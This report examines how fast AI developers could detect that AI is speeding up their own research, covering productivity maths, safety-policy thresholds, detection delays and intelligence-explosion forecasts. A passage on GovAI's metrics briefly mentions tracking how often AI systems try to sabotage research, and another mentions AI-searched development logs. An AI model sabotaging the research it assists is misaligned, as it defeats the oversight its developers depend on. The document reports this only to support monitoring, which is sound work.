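# How quickly AI developers can detect that AI is speeding up AI research

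## What counts as acceleration, and what it means to detect it late

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, devising training methods, writing code and running experiments on large clusters of chips. Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their own models for much of this work, often before releasing them to the public.

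Faster research would produce better models sooner, and those models could speed up the research again. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It gives two reasons for concern: people would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to notice dangerous new capabilities and respond. Several developers' safety policies therefore treat a speed-up of AI research as a danger threshold, meaning a level that calls for much stronger protections.

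Such a threshold helps only if someone notices in time that it has been crossed. How soon anyone can notice depends first on what they measure, and people use "acceleration" to mean at least four different things.

### Four quantities

The task share is the fraction of research work that AI does. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The speed multiplier is a developer's current rate of AI progress divided by its historical rate, so 2x means making two years of progress at the historical rate in one year. The multiplier can rise for many reasons, including a bigger budget or a lucky discovery, so AI's contribution to it is a separate quantity. "AI R&D acceleration" here means any multiplier above 1x, whatever the cause.

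Speeding up one task can speed up a researcher's overall work by much less. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 reading, planning experiments and discussing results. An AI system makes her coding three times as fast and changes nothing else. The same work now takes 20 + 20/3, or about 26.7 hours, so her uplift is 1.5x. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the work that does not get faster limits the overall speedup. Even if coding took no time, she would still have 20 hours of other work, so her uplift would be 2x.

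The organisation gains less than she does, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: the R&D speedup equals the gain in labour to the power 0.55 times the gain in compute to the power 0.45. If every researcher gains 1.5x and compute does not change, the speedup is 1.5^0.55, or about 1.25x. This company could truthfully announce that AI writes all its code and has tripled its programmers' speed, while its overall progress had sped up by about a quarter.

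Kwa did a similar calculation with a real figure. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that other work got no faster. He used a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) in which each extra piece of code adds value, but less than the one before. This gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x, and an R&D speed-up of about 1.8x. Doubling R&D speed would require an uplift of about 3.5x.

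The code count is the weak point. AI-written code may take 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a central estimate that Kwa calls "sketchy." If it does, and AI helps less with high-stakes code, uplift drops to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Self-reported productivity gains differ from the multiplier even more. METR published an investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Under Greenblatt's rule, a company-wide uplift of 12x would give a multiplier of nearly 4x. So either the staff overestimate their gains, or too few employees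 had that model for long enough, or labour contributes less to progress than the rule assumes.

The task share can also understate acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision. METR dates the speedup to around October 2025. Anyone tracking only the end-to-end share would have seen very little for several months after that, presumably because AI was helping people who still led the work.

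A new kind of model can speed up AI progress even if AI did none of the research behind it. Epoch AI, a research group, reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic, as Rodriguez reports, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

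### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic has the most detailed definition. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, the company considers its AI R&D threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

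- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI help, where "extended" means at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that a continued trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

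Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 9x. A doubled year has to bring about 81x, because the gains multiply. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27x, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. On these figures, doubling overall progress requires tripling software progress. The difference between the two measures matters when comparing proposals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, places the danger level at 3x and the warning at 2x, but both numbers refer to software progress alone. Converted to overall progress with Anthropic's example, they become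 2x and 1.5x.

Anthropic's wording was looser in version 3.0 (February 2026), which described compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its changelog that this could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, and from version 3.1 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling researchers' productivity gives a multiplier of only about 1.5x, so the productivity reading would have set a much lower threshold.

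OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The upper level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 (a 5x speedup), sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI use that has substantially accelerated progress relative to historical rates, but gives no number. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic brought five versions into effect between February and July 2026), so the wording at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed since.

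A developer that measured a 2x multiplier would have reached Anthropic's speed threshold but be well short of OpenAI's upper threshold. Whether it had reached Google DeepMind's would depend on how someone interpreted "substantially".

### Detection latency

Detection latency is the time from when the speed multiplier passes a stated level to when a responsible person learns of it with stated confidence. For the same events, the latency depends on the level chosen, who counts as responsible, and how confident that person must be.

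Suppose a developer's true multiplier passes 1.5x on January 1 and 2x on May 1. Its analysts' best estimate first reaches 2x on September 1. The head of safety reads their memo on October 1, which also shows with 95 percent confidence that the multiplier is above 1.5x. The analysts can't tell her with 95 percent confidence that it is above 2x until March 1 of the next year.

| Level that starts the clock | Who has to know | Confidence required | Detection latency |
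|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Analysts | Best estimate | 4 months |
| 2x | Head of safety | Best estimate | 5 months |
| 2x | Head of safety | 95 percent | 10 months |
| 1.5x | Head of safety | 95 percent | 9 months |

All four rows describe one company with one set of instruments. A developer that claims to detect acceleration "within four months" tells outsiders very little unless it also says which row it means.

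The choice of confidence level affects when an acceleration counts as detected. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by The Indian Express. A reader who accepts best estimates would call that roughly a doubling, but one who wants 95 percent confidence in a full doubling would need more evidence.

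Analysts can only date the start point afterwards, because a multiplier is a ratio of rates, and rates have to be measured over a period of time.

### Delay inside the definition

Some of the delay comes from the threshold's wording. The clearest example is OpenAI's requirement that a speed-up last several months. Even with perfect measurements, OpenAI could not declare this route to the upper level met until those months had passed.

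Forethought's first warning sign builds in more delay. It requires three years' worth of software progress within 18 months, plausibly due to AI. The long window seems justified because it guards against a fluke. If the pace jumps overnight from 1x to exactly 2x, however, the sign appears only after the full 18 months. If it jumps straight to 3x, the note's danger level, the sign appears after nine months, when the window contains nine months of progress at the old pace and 27 months' worth at the new one, or 36 in all. The note also allows a shorter test, one year of progress in six months, when AI is highly likely to be the cause. That cuts the two delays to six months and three months.

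The author concedes that this sign would fail if there were a sudden jump. The note therefore adds a second sign that does not require progress to have already sped up. It is an evaluation of whether AI can carry out many AI R&D tasks autonomously.

Because Anthropic's definition includes the words "or expect", the company can declare the threshold met on a forecast, before a doubled rate has shown up in finished models. Detection latency could therefore in principle be negative. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has now stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

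### A warning or a record

Even an accurate measurement is a warning only if it leaves time to act. Detection latency plus response time (the time from an alarm until protective measures are in force) must be shorter than the time the multiplier takes to climb from the alarm level to the danger level.

Suppose acceleration takes 12 months to climb from the alarm level of 2x to the danger level of 3x, and protective measures take four months to put in place. With the five-month latency in the table, the developer is ready three months before acceleration reaches the danger level. With the ten-month latency, it is ready two months after, even though it waited for better evidence and its finding was correct.

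Developers probably can't put the necessary protections in place quickly. For its AI R&D threshold, Anthropic plans unusually ambitious security projects and centralised logs of all critical development activity, which AI systems would search for problems. Even a company that began such work on the day it confirmed a doubling would spend some time past the threshold without these protections. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding protections.

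### When experts read the same data differently

An alarm also has to persuade people about what comes next, and the CSET workshop gives reason to doubt that measurements alone can do this. Its participants came from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research gets automated. The report describes four:

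- **Explosion.** AI takes over an ever larger fraction of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way.
- **Fizzle.** Automation increases in the same way, but a given amount of research effort yields too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some activities stay out of AI's reach and hold overall progress to a manageable pace.
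- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

A multiplier of 1.5x today is compatible with all of these. The researcher in the earlier example had a multiplier of 1.5x and a ceiling of 2x, but someone at the start of an explosion could have the same multiplier with no ceiling nearby.

New evidence does not easily show which camp is right, because each can readily explain results that seem to contradict its view. Toner and colleagues use the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress attribute this to a limit on general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI automates a larger share of tasks, the second group takes this as a sign that rapid progress will continue. The first group replies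 that those tasks were easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. The workshop concluded that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme scenario in advance.

This finding comes from a day and a half of argument among one group of experts in 2025, and it doesn't show that data never change minds. Greenblatt, whose name is on the CSET report, had expected much less speed-up in 2026 and said after METR's investigation of Anthropic that he had been seriously wrong, according to Rodriguez. But the harder question of whether bottlenecks will stop the acceleration is still unresolved. METR looked for shortages of computing power, training data and algorithmic ideas, and found none likely to stop it within a year. It was not confident in that result because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Toner and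 colleagues had described the same difficulty. When nobody has yet observed a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether one exists but hasn't started to slow progress.

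## Adding up the delays between faster research and a reported number

Faster research takes a long time to show up in a benchmark trend. Researchers first have to produce more results, and a training run has to use them. After the run finishes, staff evaluate the model, and a few more models have to follow before anyone can see a trend. Analysts then look for the cause, and someone reviews the finding and reports it. Developers have published little about how long these steps take, so any estimate of the total delay rests partly on assumptions.

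### From faster research to a better model

The speed-up itself can happen quickly. In one chart of AI spending at OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Most of the increase took about a month. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that it began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company can see its own spending the same day, though more spending does not necessarily mean more progress.

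Research results take longer to add up because most of them are small. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements averaging about 4 percent each. METR estimated that each 1 percent took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full speedup took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work. The 16-hour figure comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain.

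A large developer has many more researchers, but the gains still take months to become visible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that a given capability takes a third as much training compute as it did a year before. If a developer's software research doubled in pace overnight, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead. After three months, the developer's methods would be about 32 percent more efficient than they would otherwise have been.

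The same paper estimates how efficiency affects the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Its estimates imply that a 32 percent efficiency gain adds about 1.8 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Three months of doubled software research would therefore raise the score by less than twice that difference, and only once the developer had trained a model using everything it had learned.

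Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, is hard to redesign halfway through, so a result that arrives a week after a run starts may have to wait for the next one. Assuming large runs start every six months, the average wait is three months. Researchers also have to check that a method works at full size, because a small experiment can be a poor guide to the gain in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms brought gains of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale.

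Some improvements avoid these delays. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, compares how long different improvements take to feed back into research. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. The essay argues that the very short feedback loops would soon stop producing gains if nothing else improved, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

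Training adds weeks or months to the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its V3 technical report (2024) that pretraining the model took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Larger runs at other companies may take longer.

Outsiders then have to wait until the model is released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The gap may now be shorter. If Willison's guess is right, OpenAI staff had Astra for about six weeks at most before its release, though training could have ended well before they got it. The developer doesn't have to wait, and it can test saved copies of a model before training ends.

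### An eleven-month example

One good model might be a fluke, so analysts will want several before they call something a trend. If they want three, and models appear every two months, the third arrives four months after the first. (How many models they need depends on how noisy the scores are.)

They also have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that grew. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest gaps in public knowledge are the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, the split of research spending between people, data and computing, and direct measures of what models contribute. The group found no public data on how much developers spend running AI models for research. Its own calculation, dated September 2026, relies on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. A developer has its own accounts, so it could do this much faster if it had kept the right records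 before the speed-up.

The table adds up the delays at a developer whose research pace doubles overnight.

| Step | Months, one after another | Months added, with overlap | Basis | Shorter when research speeds up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results accumulate | 3 | 3 | Assumption | Yes |
| Results wait for the next large run | 3 | 0 | Assumption | Yes |
| The run finishes | 2 | 2 | DeepSeek's report | Little |
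| Staff evaluate the model | 1 | 1 | Assumption | Little |
| Two more models arrive | 4 | 4 | Assumption | Yes |
| Analysts find the cause | 2 | 0 | Assumption | Partly |
| Managers review and report | 1 | 1 | Assumption | Little |
| Total | 16 | 11 | | |

Overlapping these steps shortens the total delay by five months, because results can accumulate while the developer waits for the next run, and analysts can study the cause while the later models are still in training. An outsider who can test only released models would be a few weeks to seven months further behind. Seven months is the gap between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

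Eleven months is an illustrative figure, but a reasonable one. METR published its investigation of Anthropic about 13 months after the speed-up began, though people inside the company may have known much sooner.

Faster research shortens some of these delays. If research moves twice as fast, the same results accumulate in half the time, and new models may arrive twice as often. Training runs shorten less, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to train bigger models, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Reviews also shorten less, because they still depend on busy people.

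In the overlapping version, seven of the eleven months would shrink with research speed and four would not. At a constant multiplier of m, the chain takes 7/m + 4 months. Progress during that time, in months at the old rate, is m times as much, or 7 + 4m:

| Constant multiplier | Length of the chain | Progress before the report, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 11 months | 11 |
| 2x | 7.5 months | 15 |
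| 4x | 5.75 months | 23 |
| 8x | 4.9 months | 39 |

As research speeds up, the total delay gets shorter, but more progress happens during it. The steps that speed up along with research always take seven months' worth of progress. Almost all of the increase comes from the training run, the evaluation and the review. A developer worried about very fast progress would therefore benefit most from shortening those three steps, for instance by testing models during training or by using measurements that need no new model.

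### What a delay costs

So far the multiplier has jumped once and stayed put. If it keeps rising, delay costs more. Suppose it starts at 1 and doubles every T months. After a delay of L months it has reached 2^(L/T). Adding up the pace over the whole delay gives the progress made, in months at the old rate:

(T / ln 2) × (2^(L/T) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. With T = 6 and L = 12, the multiplier doubles twice, to 4. The formula gives 8.66 × 3, or 26 months of progress in a year.

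| How the multiplier moves | Delay | Multiplier at the end | Progress, in months at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 3 months | 1.4x | 3.6 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 12 months | 4x | 26 |
| Doubles every 3 months | 12 months | 16x | 65 |
| Jumps to 2x and stays there | 12 months | 2x | 24 |

A three-month delay hardly matters in the first case, because the developer makes 3.6 months of progress instead of the three it expected. A year's delay is much worse, and halving the doubling time makes it two and a half times as bad.

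Over one year, a constant 2x multiplier produces 24 months of progress, and a multiplier that doubles every six months produces 26. An analyst who looked only at total progress after a year could easily confuse the two. In the second year, the constant multiplier adds another 24 months of progress, while the doubling multiplier adds 104.

The formula also assumes that the pace is 1x when the delay begins. If the developer is watching for 2x, the delay begins at 2x, and every figure for progress doubles. With T = 6, a twelve-month delay then ends at 8x, and the progress made during it equals 52 months of work at the 1x pace.

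### How fast the multiplier could rise

Everything now depends on T, and researchers disagree about it enormously.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make better AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. They estimate the strength of this loop from three relationships:

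- Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research effort eventually buys about 1 percent more efficiency.
- A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points to a model.
- Each ECI point raises research effort by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

If each point brought 15 percent more research effort, a 1 percent gain in efficiency would lead to about 1 percent more research effort, which would produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency. If each point brought more than 15 percent, each round of improvement would be larger than the last.

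The paper roughly estimates the real figure at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any uplift for engineers. Anthropic staff later reported an uplift of 4x, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, an initial 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of a little under 0.6 percent, then a little over 0.3 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. AI can therefore speed up research considerably even below the threshold, especially while developers keep adding people and chips.

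The authors think 4x is very likely an overestimate. Greenblatt's rule would also cut the 9 percent to about 5 percent.

The figure may rise, however. It is an average since early 2025, and a new model today probably helps researchers more than a new model did then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If the models responsible gained fewer than seven points, the rise from 4x to the 12x that Anthropic staff estimated by November would, taken at face value, put the return above 15 percent per point. METR's much lower estimate of the speed-up is a reason to doubt that rise.

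In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with the number of people one infected person infects. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. According to the paper, a developer can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1. A measured multiplier therefore does not establish whether a developer has passed this threshold.

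Davidson and Houlden (2025), in the Forethought study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, model software progress once AI can do all the research, with computing power held fixed. They put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance that more than ten years would at about 20 percent. If the multiplier on progress starts at 1x, it must double about every 4.4 months to fit three years into one, and about every 2.3 months to fit ten. One of them later conceded to a reader that the limits of software progress are much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, which should shift more probability to the dramatic outcomes.

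The fastest well-known forecast is the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast for its *AI 2027* scenario (2025), in which AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 5 in March 2027, 25 in August and 250 in November. The rise from 5 to 25 implies a doubling about every two months, and the rise from 25 to 250 implies one about every month. The multipliers cover only software, so overall progress would speed up less. The AI Futures Project has since revised its model.

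*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* offers a way to check such numbers using "generation time", the time it takes for one improvement to start helping with the next. If the gains come from new models and a generation takes six months, then a six-month doubling time requires every generation to double the pace of research. A three-month doubling time requires each generation to quadruple it, and a two-month doubling time requires an eightfold gain, unless generations get much shorter.

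The author expects the loops to get shorter, but only up to a point, because each loop takes some minimum time. In this account, the multiplier rises while AI takes over the research, levels off at some high value, and falls when AI nears whatever limits its abilities. The plateau could still be dangerous, since a constant 10x multiplier would bring a decade of progress every year.

Shorter model generations would not necessarily help with detection. Suppose each new model raises the pace of research by 40 percent and analysts need three models to see a trend. By the time the third is in use, research is 2.7 times as fast as it was before the first, whether the three models arrived over 18 months or over 3 months.

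### What could hold it down

Experiments are the most obvious obstacle, because a developer could run a million AI researchers and still have only one set of chips to test their ideas on. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Under Greenblatt's rule, ten times the labour with the same compute gives a speed-up of about 3.5x, and a hundred times the labour gives about 12.6x, so adding labour always helps, though less than proportionally. But if labour can't substitute for experiments at all beyond some point, extra researchers soon add nothing. Two economists tried to measure how well labour substitutes for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

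Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs. There is evidence that algorithmic gains are larger at frontier scale, which suggests that some methods help only with enough compute. A developer could then discover such methods faster than it could buy the chips to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods.

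Because of diminishing returns, a developer may also see a real burst of acceleration that soon stops. If a piece of code already gets half of the theoretical performance out of a chip, no researcher can more than double its speed. Amdahl's law limits training in a similar way. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive processes, the total cost of training can never fall by more than half.

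Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI improves most easily at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. It may improve more slowly at judging which research directions are worth pursuing. Data could be another limit, since some researchers believe most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Money, electricity and politics also matter. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

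According to the METR note, the evidence is not overwhelming for any of the technical bottlenecks. Forecasters have tended to give the bottlenecks more weight. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Both groups answered more than a year before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

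### How much delay each view allows

The table turns these views into deadlines for a developer whose multiplier has just reached 2x. One column gives the time until the multiplier reaches 3x, the danger level in the previous section's example. The other gives the delay in which the developer would make progress that would have taken 12 months at the old rate.

| What happens after 2x | Time until 3x | Delay that costs 12 months of progress |
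|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks hold it at 2x | Never | 6 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 7 months | 5.2 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 3.5 months | 4.6 months |
| Doubles every 3 months | 1.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Doubles every 2 months, as in the early part of *AI 2027* | 1.2 months | 3.2 months |

The last column varies little, even between very different forecasts. A developer has six months to notice the speedup before a year's worth of progress has gone by if bottlenecks hold progress at 2x, and a little over three months if the multiplier doubles every two months. The eleven-month chain is too slow in both cases, and so is the 7.5-month chain that results when research at a constant 2x shortens some of the steps.

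The time until 3x varies far more, and preparing protective measures takes up part of it. If the measures take four months, as in the earlier example, a developer whose multiplier doubles every 12 months has three months to detect that it has passed 2x. If the multiplier doubles every six months, the developer would reach 3x two weeks before the measures were ready, even if it detected 2x on the first day.

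## Choosing indicators by how early they move and how much they prove

A developer with only a few months to react needs an indicator that changes before three models are finished, such as how much work its researchers give to AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little help). But the indicators that change first are also the least directly tied to AI progress, since agents can do a lot of work that doesn't improve any model.

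The table lists seven kinds of indicator in rough order of speed. Each delay is the time between research speeding up and the first useful reading. All the delays are estimates, and the last three rows use the timings from the eleven-month example.

| Indicator | How often a developer can read it | Delay that remains | How it can move without faster research | How it can stay flat while research speeds up |
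|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent activity and compute spent on agents | Daily | Days | Staff give agents low-value work | The company restricts agents, or the gains come from better ideas |
| Code merged | Daily | A few weeks, to smooth out noise | AI writes longer or less useful code | AI helps mainly with experiments and planning |
| Share of research tasks led by AI | Monthly | 1 to 2 months | AI takes over tasks that weren't holding anything up | AI helps people who still lead the work |
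| Staff surveys | Monthly or quarterly | 1 to 3 months | Staff overrate a new tool | Staff get used to the tool and expect more of it |
| Algorithmic efficiency and pretraining loss | During and after each large run | 3 to 5 months | More chips, or data closer to the test text, lower the loss | The gains come after pretraining |
| Benchmark scores of internal models | With each model or saved copy | 6 months for one model, 10 for a trend | The model is bigger, or its training targets the benchmark | The benchmark has become too easy |
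| Scores of released models | With each release | A few weeks to 7 months more than for internal models | As for internal models | The developer keeps its best model private |

Released models can be very slow to reveal a change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, using data that include a model from November 2025, 19 months later. An earlier analysis might have found the acceleration too, but it would still have needed several models released after April 2024.

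### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The paper came out in March from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Four of the metrics concern only human oversight of the research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage it. The other ten bear on how much of the research AI does or how fast it goes. The paper groups them by method, but they can also be sorted by delay:

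- Within days, a company can read its list of actions that AI may take without human approval, how researchers divide their time, and how compute divides between different research activities.
- Within weeks or a quarter, it can survey staff about their productivity and about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and work out what share of its R&D spending goes on compute.
- With each new model, it can run tests of AI R&D skills, such as replicating a machine learning paper.
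- After several months or more, it can get results from trials that compare people with and without AI, estimate the yearly gain in compute efficiency, and see changes in the number of researchers and the spread of their performance.

The permission list changes early because a company has to authorise an agent to do something before the agent does it, although the agent may then do it rarely or badly. Scores on tests of AI R&D skills can also change before research speeds up, since the tests measure what a model could do. These tests mostly cover software engineering, and they don't measure how far a company is from automating the rest of AI R&D.

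Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to directing agents and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking that people do away from the screen, and staff may not like it.

Falling headcount is a poor warning that AI is taking over the work. AI can make the remaining human work more valuable, so a company could keep hiring until very little of that work was left.

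Compute efficiency is the only one of the ten indicators that directly tracks the pace of progress, but it is also one of the slowest to change. The paper defines it year over year, which adds to the delay. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that efficiency growth jumps from threefold to ninefold a year. Three months later, the year-over-year figure covers nine months at the old pace and three at the new one, so it shows about fourfold growth. An analyst might easily mistake that for an unusually good year at the old pace.

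### Busy agents and more code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has the best public data on agent activity. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record, but OpenAI had far more chips than in 2025, so agents may not be the only cause.

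The amount of agent work also depends on company rules. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Someone tracking only Astra would have mistaken this shift for a collapse in research.

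Some of OpenAI's less striking findings may be better evidence. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This suggests that agents are removing a real obstacle. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

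Merged code is a step closer to research output, because someone has accepted it into the company's systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold increase from which Kwa derived an uplift of 2.8x.

Kwa's basic formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding, but that share may change when code becomes easier to produce. A sensible researcher will code more if code can replace the rest of her job, for instance because she can run twenty experiments instead of thinking hard about one. Otherwise, she will shift her time to the rest of the job. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, CES (constant elasticity of substitution), in which a higher elasticity means that code replaces other work more easily.

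| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the basic formula) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift barely changes because a bigger coding speed-up goes with less time spent coding. This is partly a coincidence, because an 8-fold rise in output is close to the roughly 7.4-fold rise at which the two effects cancel almost exactly. A developer could find out which row applies to it by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

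The share of time spent coding before AI matters much more. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.9x, if the share were 30 percent, and 4.3x if it were 70 percent.

He also had to decide how valuable the extra code is. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, his estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x, before any allowance for wordier code. Some of the code may hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include two pieces of code that nobody would have written by hand: a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete redo of a study's statistics for a single check. But the formula counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate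 would rise to 3.2x.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush guesses that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula converts that to an uplift of 1.6x, and Greenblatt's rule converts the uplift to a speed multiplier of about 1.3x. Kwa's own basic estimate gives 1.8x from the same code count. Anthropic could narrow the gap by taking a random sample of merged code and estimating how much of it anyone would have bothered to write in 2024.

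The count of code per person is more useful as a trend than as a measurement. At Anthropic, it was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. If the increase added no value, the average line must have become about a third as valuable within six months. Kwa raises the possibility that researchers stopped reading the code and let it bloat, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

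### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

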